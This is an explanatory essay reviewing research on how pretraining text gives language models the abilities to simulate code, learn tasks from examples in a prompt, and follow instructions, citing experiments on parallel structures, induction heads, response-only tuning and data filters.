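Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points, but that test closely resembles the traces. Finding inputs improved much less, and repairing bugs didn't improve, so difficulty simulating code line by line may not be what limits a model of this size on practical work.

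The top row matters more for the debate. Without any traces, the model predicted 45 per cent of outputs correctly, which is hard to do by guessing. Ordinary training text had evidently taught it to run many simple programs, which the Java thought experiment might not lead one to expect. But that text presumably included many tests, manuals and worked examples, so the score can't show whether programs alone would have been enough.

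On the output-prediction test, the full-sized model predicted 96.9 per cent of intermediate states exactly. It got 88 per cent of final outputs right when it wrote out a trace, but only 58 per cent when it had to give the returned value immediately in the same format. It got 94 per cent right when it reasoned in ordinary language, although this took more than twice as many tokens. The model can simulate a program well, but it depends on writing down the steps.

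### Training without comments

Several studies have removed comments from code, with mixed results. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) trained models to translate between C++, Java and Python without matched programs, using code with and without comments. English comments might help by giving the three languages some shared vocabulary. With 25 candidate translations, keeping the comments changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.6 points, depending on the direction of translation. With a single candidate, the effects were larger but inconsistent. Keeping comments raised accuracy by 4 points from Java to C++ but lowered it by 11 points from Java to Python.

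*Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* (2024) removed comments and other unused text from Python code before pretraining, then tested the models on logic problems. The models kept some of their accuracy on one of the tests. Also shuffling the variable names, so that a reader could no longer follow a value from one line to the next, destroyed performance on every task. This suggests that the models had learned something useful from how the parts of a program depend on each other, a pattern present in code even without comments or tests. Performance on logic problems is only indirect evidence about running code.

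Comments seem to help bug-fixing mainly by giving information about the program being fixed. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that training with comments did not help when the buggy code had no comments. Supplying comments with the buggy code raised the share of exactly correct repairs from 2.78 to 9.80 per cent for one model trained with comments.

None of these experiments removed the tests, which are the closest thing in a code corpus to labels for what programs do. Deleting them would also remove a lot of ordinary code, so a cleaner experiment would keep every test but replace the expected values with wrong ones of the same type. For example, `len("cat")` might equal 5 in one file and 2 in another. The manuals and worked examples would need the same treatment. If the model still learned to predict outputs, it must have learned from the rest of the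 code. If it failed, the false values might have misled it, so it would be useful to compare it with a model trained with the expected values blanked out.

### What is left of the disagreement

Bender and Koller can reply that the successes with code support their argument. The robot's grids, Meta's traces and the tests in ordinary repositories all show what programs do, which is the information they said a model would need. Code is also an especially easy case, because the value of an expression can often be written next to it, such as 3 beside `len("cat")`, whereas the word "coconut" refers to a physical object. A model may learn that coconuts are hard and round and grow on palms, but these are relations between words, which the octopus could have learned too.

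Their critics can answer that web text is full of grounding if displayed results count as grounding. People write down questions with answers, foreign words with translations and code with its output. Merrill and colleagues point out that ordinary sentences can also work like assertions. For example, someone who writes "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" asserts that two descriptions refer to the same animal. The claim that meaning can't be learned from form alone might then be true, but it wouldn't apply to any model pretrained on a web crawl. This reply seems right for program code, since the proposed definition of meaning requires only inputs and outputs, and Jin and Rinard showed that a standard language model can learn from them.

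The disagreement is harder to resolve for natural language, because the two sides may not accept the same evidence. Bender and Koller write that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if systems trained without translation pairs came to translate as well as supervised ones. But they suggest that such a result could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of their argument could say the same about any other task a text-trained model learned, and then no result about what models can do would count against the argument.

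## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Many language models continue the prompt "fly: flew, sing: sang, go:" with "went", although the prompt contains no mention of the past tense. This is in-context learning, performing a task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. GPT-2's translations and GPT-3's colour names relied on in-context learning.

Writers rarely list dozens of inputs with their outputs and leave the last output blank, so it is puzzling that ordinary text teaches models to learn a task from examples. Some pages come close, such as verb tables, glossaries, football results and the labelled translations in PaLM's corpus. A model can better predict the next row of a table if it works out from the earlier rows what the columns contain. But such pages are probably too rare to explain the whole ability, so researchers have looked for something more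 common that trains the same skill.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-context learning needs little explanation. Text comes from many kinds of source, and a model that uses the context to adapt to the source will have a lower loss, so training should make it adapt. Experiments on synthetic data supported this. However, the paper defines in-context learning broadly, as predictions improving as the context grows. A model could get better at predicting a novel by reusing the characters' names and still be unable to learn a task from three examples.

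### Phrases that follow one template

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, proposed that models acquire in-context learning from parallel structures, pairs of phrases in one stretch of text that follow a similar template. In their example, a medical article contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". The researchers split each phrase into a context $c$ and a final token $x$, here "mortality rates again in" and "2015". Two phrases form a parallel structure if their contexts and final tokens come from the same distribution. Such a pair resembles two examples of one small task, such as supplying the year for a statistic.

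The template can be much looser. "We will estimate" and "it can be" fit the same template because both have a subject, a modal verb and a main verb.

Two phrases are too little data for an ordinary statistical test of whether they share a distribution. Chen and colleagues instead relied on the idea that training on one example of a task should improve predictions on another. They took a trained model with weights $w$ and updated it with one gradient step, of size $\eta$, on the earlier phrase $(c_f, x_f)$:

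$$w_f = w + \eta\,\nabla_w \log p(x_f \mid c_f; w)$$

The strength of the parallel structure is the resulting gain in log-probability for the later phrase $(c_l, x_l)$:

$$\alpha = \log \frac{p(x_l \mid c_l; w_f)}{p(x_l \mid c_l; w)}$$

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "2013" a probability of 0.020 after "Infant mortality in", and 0.026 once it has trained on the earlier phrase. The strength is then $\ln(0.026/0.020) = 0.26$. If training on "a cup of tea" raised the probability only to 0.0201, the strength would be 0.005. A token that already had a probability of 0.9 could gain at most 0.11, so high strengths should mostly go to tokens that are hard to predict from the few words before them. The gradient step is only a way of measuring similarity, since the weights don't change when a model learns from a prompt.

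A window of 1,024 tokens has over half a million pairs of positions where two phrases could end, so scoring them all separately would have taken too long. Chen and colleagues took two shortcuts. They fixed where phrases begin, using all the preceding text as the context of an earlier phrase and at most about a dozen tokens for a later one. They also trained on 128 earlier phrases at once, so a high score shows only that something in the batch resembled the later phrase. On a sample of 10,000 windows, these approximate scores correlated at 0.71 with scores computed one phrase at a time.

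### Replacing the final tokens

To test their hypothesis, Chen and colleagues took the highest-scoring pairs and replaced the final token of each later phrase with a random one, so that "Infant mortality in 2013" might become "Infant mortality in cupboard". They repeated this at four levels, from the top 5 per cent of pairs to the top 20 per cent. Training from scratch was too expensive, so they continued training four existing GPT-2 models on a public imitation of WebText. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

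They then tested the models on nine tasks, including changing a verb's tense, telling synonyms from antonyms, copying, and recognising palindromes. Each prompt contained 64, 96 or 128 examples. The table shows accuracy in percentage points above guessing, averaged over the tasks:

| Model (parameters) | Clean text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures damaged | Other long-range links damaged |
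|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | about 22.5 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 37.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 37.6 |

Damaging the parallel structures lowered accuracy above chance by an average of 51.1 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for random replacement. The effect of random replacement varied between models, lowering accuracy above chance by about 23 per cent in the smallest but raising it slightly in the two largest.

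The effect holds as models grow, as Chen and colleagues write, but it shrinks from about 77 per cent in the smallest model to 37 or 38 per cent in the two largest. The two largest lost 42 or 43 per cent when compared with the models trained with random noise, which is probably the fairer comparison. Whether the effect would keep shrinking in larger models is unknown.

Exact repetition doesn't account for the whole effect. When the researchers spared pairs of phrases that ended in the same two tokens, accuracy still fell by 37.9 per cent. They also tested another explanation, that any dependence on distant text gives useful practice. They damaged tokens that were easier to predict from the whole preceding text than from the last few words, but left the parallel structures alone. Accuracy fell by 17.5 per cent (last column of the table).

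A model might also fail because it can no longer do a task it recognises. To check, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task. The models trained on damaged parallel structures then scored between 49.9 and 62.4 per cent, depending on size, and those trained with random noise scored between 50.4 and 62.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly lost the ability to infer a task from a prompt. This seems right, although fine-tuning could also have restored some lost skill.

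### Grammar, labels and distrust

Some of the detected structures look like labelled examples, such as a basketball player's name followed by the player's position. Others were a pronoun followed by a verb, or two line breaks followed by a year. The pronoun and verb pairs reflect English grammar rather than a document convention, and the verb doesn't label the pronoun. Chen and colleagues don't report how much each type contributed, so the share of the 51.1 per cent that came from implicit supervision is unknown. The two phrases of a pair were typically about 300 tokens apart, which suggests that most pairs did not come from neighbouring rows of a list or table. Damaging only lists and tables, and comparing the effect with that of equal damage to ordinary prose, would separate the contribution of document conventions from that of grammar.

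The random tokens may also have taught the models to ignore patterns in earlier text. They replaced exactly the words that those patterns had made easier to predict, so a model that followed the patterns would incur a large penalty. The control doesn't have this effect, because it damages predictable and unpredictable words alike.

This explanation fits one of the stranger results. Accuracy on the copying task still fell by 81.8 per cent when the researchers left exact repetitions in the training text intact. Chen and colleagues suggest that models generalise from one kind of parallel structure to another. That may be right, but models that had learned to rely less on patterns in general would show the same drop.

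Chen and colleagues used noise because GPT-2 could already learn in context, and excluding the tokens from further training would have left that ability in place. Their experiment is good evidence that a model can lose the ability when patterns become unreliable, but weaker evidence that these patterns created it. Testing that would require training new models from scratch.

### Hidden topics, rare names and copying

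Another account starts from the fact that most documents have one topic or one kind of source throughout. Xie and colleagues (2021), as Chen and colleagues summarise their work, generated artificial documents whose segments all came from the same hidden source, and models trained on these documents learned in context. With $\theta$ for the source, an ideal reader predicts the next token by

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

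Suppose that one page in a thousand is a list of countries and their capitals, and that a line like "Peru: Lima" is a hundred times likelier there than on other pages. After one such line, the odds are still ten to one against the page being such a list. After two they are ten to one in favour, and after three a thousand to one. This reasoning explains why extra examples help so much. It overlaps with the explanation based on parallel structures, since two phrases that share a distribution are much like two segments that share a source. It works less well for tasks that no source in the corpus resembles.

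Chan and colleagues (2022) emphasised rare items that appear in bursts. A minor character's name may appear often in one novel and nowhere else, so a model predicting the text gains much more from using the earlier chapters than from storing facts about her in its weights. In their experiments, in-context learning improved as the number of rare classes grew. But they trained on sequences of labelled examples, much like prompts, so their results don't show how much practice at in-context learning web text provides. A later theoretical paper, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), finds that giving rare cases more weight helps a model select the right task but makes it generalise worse when training data is limited.

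Olsson and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism for in-context learning based on attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Suppose "Ms Okafor" appears early in an article and the model has just read "Ms" again. One head has already stored, at the position of "Okafor", that the previous token was "Ms". A second head, called an induction head, uses this information to locate "Okafor" and raise its probability, so the model predicts it as the next token. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear suddenly during training, at the same time as in-context learning improves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes further evidence from small models, in which disabling these heads weakened in-context learning.

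Some apparent in-context learning may need no such machinery. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, prove that a model can complete word analogies from co-occurrence alone, even if it ignores word order. After "Greece Athens China Beijing Egypt", for instance, "Cairo" is a good guess because it often appears near "Egypt" and near other capitals. This would be purely bottom-up pattern learning. However, they find that logical tasks with unseen tokens require information about position. Analogies also fail if the related words appeared only in fixed positions during training.

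### Training without copying

If in-context learning is based on induction heads, a model that can hardly copy should be bad at it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 41.7 billion tokens. The text was left intact, but some tokens were excluded from the loss. For example, if "Ms Okafor" had already appeared in the context window, the next "Okafor" after "Ms" didn't count towards the loss. This rule excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens.

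The resulting model was 66 per cent less accurate than an ordinary one at continuing a repeated string of random tokens. Losing a third of the training signal doesn't explain this, because a control model with the same number of exclusions at random positions did almost as well as the ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, the control model continued 93.5 per cent of the strings correctly, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the model trained without repeats.

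Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five other country-capital pairs. The model trained without repeats averaged 19.5 per cent, almost the same as the ordinary model's 20.6. A model therefore seems able to learn many tasks in context without much ability to copy. A comparison of two 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

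In some of these tasks, the right answer could also appear among the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the ordinary model's score fell to 15.1 per cent and the other model's rose to 22.1 per cent. The second model had trained only at positions where repeating an earlier pair of tokens would have been wrong. That training discourages repetition, which helps on this version of the test, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the second model is a better learner.

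Copying helps when the answer is in the prompt. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model scored 39.2 per cent and the model trained without repeats scored 9.4. When the answer was removed from the examples, the ordinary model scored 4.7 per cent and the other scored 18.1. The ordinary model evidently got most of its correct answers by copying labels from the examples.

Extra training on copying, however, brings little benefit. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) inserted short strings of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. The best 1-billion-parameter model trained with these strings averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the model trained on natural text alone. At this size, the natural-text model was clearly better on simpler tasks, such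 as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list.

Sabry and Belz write that the inserted strings reliably increased the activity of induction heads. Their measurements support this for the two smaller model sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the natural-text model had 12 induction heads and the model trained on forward copying had 6. Disabling the strongest induction heads in the natural-text model lowered its accuracy on the simpler tasks by 19.5 per cent, while disabling random heads lowered it by 4.0 per cent. So models trained on ordinary text use these heads, even if a model trained differently can do many tasks with few of them.

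### Which documents build the copying heads

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Chen, Luo and Pan traced induction heads to particular training documents. In small models of 14 to 160 million parameters, they used influence functions to estimate how much each document strengthened a head. The most influential documents included code, database rows, LaTeX (a typesetting format for scientific papers), XML (a markup format for data) and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". When they removed the most influential documents, up to 10 per cent of the total, the heads formed later. When they repeated those documents, the heads formed sooner. Removing or repeating random documents had no such effect.

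These formats are full of human conventions, but a closing tag doesn't label its contents the way a translation labels a sentence. The influential documents weren't essential, since the heads eventually reached similar strength without them and kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the training examples for a time. Nearly all text contains some repetition, and formats like XML contain more of it.

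Chen, Luo and Pan also report that in-context learning rose and fell with the heads, and call this direct causal evidence of a link. However, they measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was late in a text than near its beginning. Şahin and colleagues found that a similar measure mostly reflects copying. By that measure, their model trained without repeats got worse during training, although it did about as well as the ordinary model on tasks that required a new answer. The document-tracing results therefore provide much more evidence about copying than about inferring a task.

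### Definitions that a reader has to use

Many pages define a term and use it later, which looks like good practice for following a prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is in *From Copying to Composition*. Their prompts defined endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The examples included "big one zud = zud-or-um", but none combined "big" with "many". A model that applies the definitions should translate "big many wug" as "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example will answer "wug-or-um".

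Six of the 17 models clearly favored the copied answer, eight favored the correct one, and three showed no clear preference. Size didn't determine the result, since a 12-billion-parameter model copied and a newer 1.7-billion-parameter model applied the definitions.

Yang and colleagues then continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter model that usually copied. Training it on a billion tokens of text that included real passages defining a term and later using it made no difference. But the model stopped copying within 50 million tokens when 3 per cent of the text consisted of artificial documents with definitions of endings followed by prompts to supply them. By the end of training it wrote the right form nearly every time. The improvement didn't carry over to other tasks that involve combining rules, even in larger models.

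In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote real passages as exercises that defined a label or rule and asked a question that required it. Fine-tuning on these exercises made the same 1.7-billion-parameter model better at classifying text when the prompt gave the categories made-up names. Accuracy rose by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three datasets. Fine-tuning had no effect on the test with word endings.

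A displayed definition may therefore teach a model little unless predicting a later token depends on it. In natural passages, a reader can usually guess how a term will be used without reading its definition. Yet some models learned the word-ending task in pretraining. One with 7 billion parameters began to give more weight to the request than to the closest example after 336 to 630 billion tokens. It scored above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens and could write the answer without being given choices at about 3.6 trillion. Natural text may provide this practice too rarely for a billion extra tokens to make a difference. The artificial documents and exercises are deliberate supervision, so they can't show what provides this practice in ordinary pretraining.

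### Models trained without human text

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether in-context learning requires human language. They used Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of DNA. Each task had a hidden rule for turning one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing it. Two nucleotides stood for 0 and 1. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the number of examples, as it did for language models on the same tasks written in digits. But with only one example, Evo2 did much worse than a baseline that always guessed the most common output.

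DNA has no tables, headings or glossaries, so at least simple forms of in-context learning can arise without document conventions. Breslow and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that parallelism or other features of human language produce the ability. The result doesn't count against parallel structures in general, because genomes contain many repeated and similar sequences, and a parallel structure requires only two stretches that follow the same distribution.

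*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports in-context learning in a model trained only on programs that another network generated, with no human text. As the generator trained, its programs became more richly structured, and the model learning from them improved on all six tasks. A model trained on text from a fixed artificial grammar was good at recalling pairs from the prompt but much weaker on the other five tasks, so the variety of patterns in the training data probably matters as well as their presence.

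## Question-and-answer pages and the ability to follow instructions

Chatbot users usually type a request without showing examples of the task, and they expect a response. A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions, often fails to give one. Given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", because pretraining text also includes lists of requests. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses.

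The web already contains many question-and-answer pairs, in forum threads, lists of frequently asked questions, exam papers and textbooks. Experiments suggest that models learn to connect requests with responses mostly during pretraining, but how much of this they learn from these pages is much less clear.

### Tuning on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2 and OLMo, using a collection of 1,030 requests with responses. They trained one copy of each model on the pairs, as usual, and another on the responses alone, with the request left blank. Training on responses alone gives the model no information about which response belongs to which request.

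They then gave the models new requests, and another language model chose the better of two responses. Each model's score is the share of comparisons it won against a copy tuned on full request-response pairs, adjusted for response length, so 50 per cent would mean equal quality. The models tuned on responses alone won about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for untuned Llama-2 and 4.7 per cent for untuned OLMo. In Stanford NLP's post on the work, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls expecting the model to produce nonsense and running the experiment only to make sure.

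Responses that begin by repeating the request would reveal the connection between the two, but fewer than 10 per cent do this, and OLMo still won 43.3 per cent of the time after the researchers removed most of the repetition. The training text also labelled its two parts "user" and "assistant", which the models might have associated with dialogues on the web. Replacing these labels with "A" and "B" lowered Llama-2's score only from 43.3 to 41.8 per cent.

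Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model already gives the right response a higher probability than a response meant for another request, but gives other kinds of text a higher probability than either. To use made-up numbers, suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a second request is 50 times likelier than the recipe, and the recipe is 100 times likelier than a paragraph about American states. If tuning makes every answer 1,000 times likelier, the recipe becomes 20 times likelier than a second request. It also stays 100 times likelier than the paragraph, even though the tuning data included no recipes.

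They tested the first part of this explanation by measuring how often a model gave a request's own response a higher probability than the response to another request chosen at random. Untuned Llama-2 did so 80.4 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4 per cent. For OLMo the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent. This test is fairly easy. Text tends to stay on the same subject, and a tiramisu recipe shares words with a request for one, so a model could often pass just by giving higher probability to text on the same subject as the request.

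### Poems, chess games and three rules

Next, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the models on a single narrow task. The poetry data, for example, consisted of 571 requests to write a poem with a given title, each followed by the poem. They also adjusted Llama-2 with three hand-written rules, without any further training. The table shows how often each model beat the instruction-tuned one, in per cent:

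| Adjustment | Llama-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Responses without requests | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three written rules | 24.4 | not reported |

A model tuned only on poems answered a question about the names of American states in prose. The model tuned on maths problems also gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, but often ended them with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data. The exceptions were the models tuned on chess, which replied to almost everything with a chess game. These single-task results are weaker evidence than the response-only ones, because each poem or recipe still came after a request for it, and a model could learn from this that requests call for responses.

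The rules are better evidence because they contain no examples at all. At each step, they multiply the base model's probability for the next token $w$, given the text so far $x$, by a second probability:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule makes the end of the text steadily more likely, by a factor that reaches about 3.3 million after 250 tokens. The second changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For instance, it makes the left angle bracket, which begins the markers around each turn, about 55 times less likely. The third makes every token already used in the response about 4.5 times less likely.

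None of these rules depends on the user's request, so their success shows that the base model could already connect requests with relevant answers. The rules mainly had to stop it from repeating itself, copying the prompt's formatting and running on too long. Removing any one rule lowered the score to between 10.4 and 16.3 per cent. The answers were still modest in quality, and Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of the three they printed, on the rules of kickball, really good.

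### What the tuning experiments leave open

These results would be much less surprising if developers had mixed instruction data into pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama-2, so they repeated the tuning experiments with OLMo, whose developers had reported that they didn't intentionally include any, and got similar results. However, they report the three rules only for Llama-2, so the purest of the tests lacks this safeguard.

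The statement by OLMo's developers rules out deliberate supervision but not implicit supervision, because the corpus still contained whatever question-and-answer pairs were in its web text. The experiments changed the models only after pretraining, so they can't show whether the connection between request and response came from forum threads and exam papers or from something else.

Headings are one alternative to question-and-answer pages. They are also a document convention, but nobody asks a question. A recipe site prints "Tiramisu" above the recipe, and an article called "How the states got their names" explains how they got them. Ordinary prose may contribute too, since each paragraph usually follows from the one before.

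### How influence functions trace an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that influenced particular answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

Retraining the model without each document in turn would be impossible, so Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which need only the trained model. These compare the direction in which the document pushes the model's weights with the direction that would make the answer likelier. If the two agree, the document has a positive influence on the answer, and if they oppose each other, its influence is negative. With $f$ for the log-probability of the answer and $L(x)$ for the loss on document $x$, the influence is

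$$I(x) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the overall training loss curves as the weights $\theta$ change. Its inverse reduces the contribution of changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from the models' pretraining data. For each model, they ranked all the documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved simple equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured influence on the whole response.

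### Answers for facts, methods for sums

The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger model, which got more obscure questions. For the maths questions, the top documents contained a full answer to only two for the smaller model and none for the larger one. This wasn't simply because the answers were missing, since for 13 of the 20 two-step sums the researchers found at least one of the required steps, such as 5 + 4 = 9, in a lower-ranked document.

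A document showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, was among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, with an average correlation of 0.32 in the smaller model, compared with 0.05 for a control question whose text already included the slope. The pattern was weaker for the equations, where Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities between the questions explain most of the correlation.

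Several of the influential documents they print are question-and-answer pages. One is a multiple-choice question about slopes, followed by its solution. Another, an answer sheet for exercises on the order of operations, was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 sums. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. Among the 50 most influential documents for the maths questions, its pages were 50 times as common as in the corpus for the smaller model, and 62 times as common for the larger model.

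Stack Exchange was about equally over-represented among the documents with the most positive and the most negative influence, and it was also common among the top documents for control questions that needed no reasoning. These pages evidently have a large effect on how the models write about maths, but the results don't establish that the question-and-answer layout matters or that the pages taught the models to answer questions. A JavaScript function that calculates a slope was also influential, though it contained no question.

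For factual questions, a plain statement of the fact could be enough. A pest-control company's page that mentions maggots in passing ranked sixth for the question of what a housefly larva is called. A Portuguese news report about a climber was one of the influential documents for the height of Everest.

A model becomes able to use a fact in some formats before others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked this during one model's pretraining. The model became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could judge whether a statement was true only in a late stage of pretraining that used longer texts. The short delay between completing sentences and answering open questions suggests that applying a fact to a question is fairly easy, at least for that model, though its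 corpus presumably contained many questions to learn from.

### How far to trust the rankings

The 5 million documents contained about 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead retrieve their answers from rare documents that the sample missed, and that the worked methods would then only be the best of what remained. They consider this unlikely, partly because the models would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers, and because the high-ranking documents were clearly relevant to the questions, although the top document for one maths question was unrelated to it.

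The calculation is also approximate, because it covers only the feed-forward layers and ignores the attention layers. Instruction-tuned versions of the models answered the questions, while the document calculations used the base versions, so the method assumes that tuning changed little of importance. This assumption matters more for explaining where instruction following comes from than for explaining arithmetic, because the models that answered the questions had already been tuned to respond to requests.

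Ruis and colleagues checked influence functions by retraining models without the most influential examples. Accuracy on reading-comprehension tests fell more than when they removed random examples. They did this only with small fine-tuning datasets, because doing the same for pretraining would have taken too much compute.

### Filters that prefer explanations

Developers now increase the share of question-and-answer text in their corpora, sometimes by filtering web pages for quality rather than by adding question-and-answer pairs. The filters keep pages that resemble examples of good text. For *The Pile* (2021), a public training corpus, those examples came from a collection similar to GPT-2's WebText.

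Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tried something new. About half of their 400,000 training examples represented good text. These came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of requests and assistant responses, and from popular answers on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random web pages. A classifier learned to tell the two halves apart, and the researchers kept the 10 per cent of pages that it scored highest. They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, varying only the good examples:

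| Examples of good text | Average of 22 tasks (0 = guessing, 100 = perfect) | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant responses and forum explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

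The new filter clearly worked best, but the reason could be the explanations, the subjects they cover or the question-and-answer layout. The classifier's only inputs were words and pairs of adjacent words, so it couldn't detect whether a page answered its own question. It may mostly have selected pages with vocabulary typical of explanations.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained the same way. Many of the pages it rated as certainly bad were well written and informative, often in a news style. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat anything other than questions and answers as low quality. Such filters remain in use. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines Li and colleagues' classifier with one of its own. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the original classifier's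 good examples as dominated by instructions and question-and-answer text.

This filtering falls between implicit and deliberate supervision. The people who wrote the selected pages were not trying to train a model, but the developers chose those pages because they resembled training data for an assistant.

Developers also take questions and answers directly from the sites that host them. The Llama 1 and RedPajama mixtures draw a third of their text from Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. In Li and colleagues' tests with smaller models, adding these sources to three less carefully filtered corpora raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but adding them to the newly filtered corpus lowered it by 1.2. Perhaps the filter had already selected enough text of this kind, but the experiment didn't test Stack Exchange separately.

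### Practising the format of the test

Some developers go further and put instruction data or question templates into pretraining. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report that the developers of Qwen, MAP-Neo and OLMo 1.7 (a later version than the one Hewitt and colleagues used) included instruction data. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining datasets to look more like question answering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all such practices "training on the test task". They argue that it distorts comparisons between models, though they distinguish it from cheating, such as training on the test's own questions.

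They compared 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point at which accuracy begins to rise above the guessing rate $r$, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is $\theta$, the advantage of the newer models. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

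The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance. Older models improved the most, and some that had scored no better than guessing now scored well above that level.

Results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, suggest that the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from the question format. Evaluators usually score these benchmarks by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models did no better than the older ones under this method, but they did much better on the same questions when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU.

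This is some evidence that naturally occurring exam pages don't play a strong role, at least for this skill. The older models' training data presumably included many multiple-choice exams from the web, yet many of these models couldn't use the format reliably until they were deliberately trained on it. The maths result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 worked examples could improve a model's reasoning as well as teach it how to lay out an answer.

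The finding also means that some of the filter's advantage on MMLU could come from familiarity with the test's question-and-answer format. The filter favours pages in that format, and a little fine-tuning would have supplied the same familiarity.

### Chatbot text in the crawl

The document that most influenced the smaller Cohere model's answer about the tallest mountain begins "Write some general trivia questions and answers". A numbered list follows, and its fifth question is about the highest mountain. The document looks very much like a chatbot's response to a user. Ruis and colleagues don't say where it came from, and Cohere might have added it deliberately.

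A chatbot conversation posted on a website is difficult to classify. The person who shares it usually wants to amuse or inform others, so it meets the definition of implicit supervision. But the chatbot learned to respond that way from instruction data, and a model that trains on the conversation learns indirectly from that data. The model can therefore show some of the effects of instruction data even if its developer added none.

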